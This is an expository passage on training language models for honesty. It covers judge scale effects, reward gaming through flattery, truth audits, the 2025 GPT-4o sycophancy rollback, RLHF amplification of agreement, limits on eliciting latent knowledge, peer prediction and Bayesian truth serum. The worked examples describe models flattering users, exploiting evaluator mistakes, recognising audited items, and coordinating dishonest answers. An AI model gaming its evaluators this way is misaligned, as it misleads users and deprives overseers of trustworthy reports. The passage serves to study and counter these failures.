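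Newer judges do well on simpler items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. After conversion to a seven-point scale, a judge's average rating was typically within 0.11 points of the human average. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points for scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 for scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Some of that gap probably comes from the labels on the −3 to 3 scale, because judges overrated toxicity on it, perhaps reading zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Changing only the scale shifted one judge's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the best three judges on the seven-point scales but among the worst three on the scale of 0 to 100, so developers who compare judges on one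 scale may choose a poor judge for another.

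## When the marker can be mistaken or influenced

Carla may accept an answer because it is right, because it looks right, or because it flatters her. Her thumbs-up is the same in each case, so an objective that uses only her verdict can't distinguish between these reasons.

The word "gaming" covers three behaviors. A model may state a false probability, such as 0.9 for an answer that Carla accepts 60% of the time. It may choose an answer because the verdict is easy to predict, such as filler that Carla is sure to reject, given with a confidence of 0. Or it may exploit the marker, either by giving a wrong answer that Carla tends to accept or by wording an answer so that she is more likely to accept it.

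### What a proper score removes

A proper score removes only the incentive to misstate probabilities. It compares the report with Carla's verdict, so the best report is the probability that she accepts the answer. This equals the probability that the answer is true only if her verdicts match the truth or her errors cancel out.

Also, under a proper score, the rest of the reward determines which answer the model learns to give. In RLCR, the expected reward for an answer with an honestly reported probability is the square of its acceptance probability. Flattery that raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore increases the expected reward as much as research that does the same, and in both cases the model can report 0.8 with perfect calibration.

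Suppose a user asks whether a proof is correct. Answer L, "it has a gap", is true with probability 0.9, but the user accepts it with probability 0.3. Answer F, "it is correct", is true with probability 0.1, but the user accepts it with probability 0.8. The table gives the expected RLCR reward for two possible confidence reports.

| Answer | Reward if the model reports the chance of acceptance | Reward if it reports the chance of truth |
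|---|---|---|
| L | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| F | 0.64 | 0.15 |

The model does best by answering F with a confidence of 0.8. Developers who compare its confidence with the marker's verdicts will find it perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is 70 percentage points higher than the probability that F is correct. Corrections for known error rates help only if those rates are the same whichever answer the model chooses.

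### Truth audits

Developers can change the incentive by checking some items themselves. If they mark a randomly chosen share r of the items according to the truth, and the model can't identify those items in advance, the chance of a favorable mark is 0.3 + 0.6r for L and 0.8 − 0.7r for F. L then has the higher chance once r exceeds 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38.

| Share audited | Chance of a favorable mark for L | Chance of a favorable mark for F | Better answer |
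|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | F |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.66 | F |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | L |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | L |

If developers audit half the items, the model gives the right answer, but the best confidence for it to report is 0.6, which is neither the chance that L is true nor the chance that the user accepts it. Developers could also ask the model for the probability that its answer is true and score that second number only on audited items. Under a strictly proper score, the best value for L is then 0.9, however few items they audit.

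They can also give audited items more weight. If 10% of the items are audited, each must count about 5.6 times as much as an ordinary one before L earns more. Heavy weights make training noisier, because a few items then determine most of the result. Audits also fail if the model can recognize audited items, since it can answer L on those and F on the rest.

In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), Lu, Wu and colleagues describe peer grading in which students predict whether their classmates' homework is correct, and an instructor spot-checks submissions and scores the predictions against what she finds. They note that when a language model scores written reviews instead, a student may get a higher expected score by making up comments. Their method breaks each review into points that the student affirms, denies or leaves out, and applies a proper scoring rule to each point. From the many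 possible rules, they choose the ones that best match the instructor's own grades.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

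In its fuller account, published on May 2, OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial by themselves, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much of the shift that data caused.

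OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval could do well in both training and testing for that reason. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

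By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users have more time to discover that a pleasing answer was wrong.

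### How a small preference for agreement grows

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly human feedback favors agreement. They used three collections in which people chose between responses, and had a language model grade each response from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

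| Collection | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Agreement is often appropriate because the user is right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what the developers ask them to judge.

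A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study training that penalizes departures from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy again multiplies each answer's original probability, here by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. They prove that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than correcting ones.

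Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. The usual method of learning a reward from comparisons would give agreeing answers an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Training would then raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 54% with β = 0.2, or to 96% with β = 0.05.

Rewarding corrections more highly on average doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the original model agrees half the time and every correction gets a reward of 0.5. A fifth of agreeing answers get 1 and the rest get 0.2, for an average of 0.36. With β = 1, agreement falls slightly, to 48%. With β = 0.2, it rises to 72%, because the stronger optimization shifts probability toward the agreeing answers that get a reward of 1.

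Shapira and colleagues found in experiments, some with deliberately biased preferences, that rewards often favored agreement and that the reward gap predicted which way behavior moved. They also derived a penalty for agreement that keeps it from rising above the original model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of training directly, it was smaller. They had a language model grade answers by values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on those grades for 1,000 steps. Emphasizing these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement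 more, by 6.97 points across 14 models, with no further training.

These small effects contrast with how current models behave. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Training on approval may not be the only cause. Some earlier work found sycophancy in models before that training, although a later test on OpenAI's models did not find it.

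### Questions that the developers cannot check

Audits don't help with questions that nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact *latent* for people who can't observe it directly. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, even about facts that are latent for its developers. But the training reward can depend only on what the developers observe.

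They define an answer as *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own beliefs. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. A system is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

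Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely belief differs from the most likely truth. If the system is rewarded for matching the evaluator's belief, then every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect but always misses one kind of bug. A system that recognizes the bug earns more reward by calling the code correct.

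Random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose the engineer misjudges 20% of programs at random, and a program is faulty with probability 0.9. The answer "faulty" then matches her label with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and "correct" matches it with probability 0.26, so the honest answer, "faulty", still earns more reward on average.

A second theorem shows that perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the engineer labels every training program correctly, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer believes" always lead to the same answer, so no reward can distinguish them. The answers differ later, on programs with bugs too subtle for her to notice. A training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may therefore produce a system that follows either rule.

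Even if developers audit every training item, they can't tell from the rewards alone whether the model will be honest on items that are too hard to audit.

Friedl and colleagues assume that every question asks for the value of one variable, and that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The theorem on learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only its own reward, so it covers a model that exploits Carla's existing errors but not one that changes her mind with flattery. Such influence would give the model another way to gain from dishonesty.

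The main objection to the second theorem is that real training methods may not be indifferent, since honesty might be easier or harder for a network to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each result is. It only rules out certainty for methods that judge a system by its behavior, so it doesn't apply to methods that examine the network's internal workings.

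Asking for probabilities wouldn't avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues point out that proper scores reward a forecaster for honesty while its forecasts are being scored, but developers want a model to remain honest after training, when nobody scores its answers. If the evaluator is always right during training, a model that reports the probability that an answer is true will earn the same Brier score as one that reports the probability that the evaluator accepts it.

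### Peer prediction

Some methods do without an evaluator's opinion of the answer. *Peer prediction* scores an answer by how well it helps someone predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. If P is the expert's probability, the model that gave answer A_s earns

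log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

where A_t is the answer to be predicted. The method repeats this for every pair of models. If seeing A_s raises the expert's probability for A_t from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5 = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69.

The underlying theorem, a standard result in peer prediction, assumes that each model has a private answer and that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how these answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by being dishonest if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

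For example, suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each says "yes" half the time, and their private answers agree 80% of the time. If both are honest, each earns 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 on average. If only one is honest and the other always states the opposite of its private answer, each earns −0.64. But if both models state the opposite, their answers again agree 80% of the time, and each earns 0.19. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium.

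The expert also has to notice when the models coordinate. If both always answer "yes", an expert who knows this will expect "yes" from the start and give both a score of 0. An expert who still uses the old probabilities will give each of them ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, more than twice the score for honest answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with different beliefs. If the beliefs of the models and experts are independent draws from the same population, and their differences are bounded, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when both groups are large enough. The required groups can be much larger than those used in practice. For example, if both of the theorem's measures of variation equal 1, there are four possible answers, and developers want the gain from dishonesty to be below 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. The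 training experiments used four models and one expert.

In those experiments, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. The questions covered 85 subjects, and training never used the correct answers. The expert had 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the model it was scoring. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

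Small experts were often better than large ones at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can guess most answers without help, while a weak one relies on the answer it is shown, so a deceptive answer harms its predictions more. The method still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas direct judges did worse than guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers found a similar pattern with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

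The pattern was not consistent across models, however. In pairs of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B higher on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B higher on only 44%. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness also varied. It was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert.

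Coordination also caused failures. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one member was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models usually still scored higher, although results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, because when all the models make the same mistake, each one's answer predicts the others' very well.

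### Bayesian truth serum

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If x_k is the share who give answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, a respondent who gives answer k earns

log(x_k / y_k) − D,

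where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the respondent's own predictions from the actual shares. The first part is the *information score*, and −D is the *prediction score*.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose 60% of respondents answer "true" and predict that 60% will do so, while 40% answer "false" and predict that 40% will answer "true". The geometric mean prediction for "true" is 0.51, so its information score is ln(0.60/0.51) = 0.16. For "false", the geometric mean prediction is 0.47 and the score is ln(0.40/0.47) = −0.16.

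Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium in a large population if respondents share the same initial beliefs and regard their own opinions as random draws from the population. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and whoever runs the mechanism doesn't need to know what the initial beliefs are.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use this score as a training reward. They treat 64 responses from one model to the same true-or-false question as the respondents. The prompt also states the user's opinion. They assume that each response repeats the user's opinion with a fixed probability and otherwise reports a random draw from the model's own belief.

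They prove that an honest prediction is best when the others follow this pattern and predict accurately. In a large enough group, an answer that repeats the user's opinion earns less on average than an honest one, even if many other responses are sycophantic. If all responses follow the same answering rule, no rule earns a higher average information score than honesty. The theorems compare rewards and don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

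The researchers tested the method on SmolLM3-3B with 800 training questions and 100 test questions. Training reduced the share of questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user stated an opinion and fell by two points when the user didn't. On three other models, the share of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. It fell by 9 points on Phi-3, but only after the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of the model to keep. Training SmolLM3-3B on correctly labeled examples reduced its changed answers to 1% at about one eightieth of the cost, so the truth serum is mainly useful when labels are scarce.

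The theory doesn't fully explain the results. Training SmolLM3-3B on the prediction score alone reduced the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on which answer the response gives. A related method, Robust BTS, increased the share by 11 points, although its proof covers groups as small as three. Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee and requires no predictions, reduced it by 15. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more, but they ran each experiment only once.

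Inaccurate predictions can make the truth serum reward sycophancy. If 90% of responses repeat the user's opinion but every response predicted 70%, the popular answer gets an information score of ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25, and the other gets ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. This penalizes the honest minority until the predictions match the actual percentages. When the researchers used only the information score, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Once every response gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, all the rewards are zero and training stops changing the model.

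As with peer prediction, the reward would be the same if every response stated the opposite of the model's belief. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that an ordinary model is unlikely to learn to do this because it starts close to honesty, and partly inverted answers get less reward. Truth audits could also detect the inversion quickly. A model that would be right 80% of the time when honest is right only 20% of the time when it inverts its answers, so it has about a 3% chance of getting at least five out of ten audited questions right.

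Factual errors are harder to catch. The 64 responses come from one model, so they share its factual errors, and the reward will preserve them. An audit can reveal such an error only if it includes a question that the model gets wrong and whose correct answer is known from another source.
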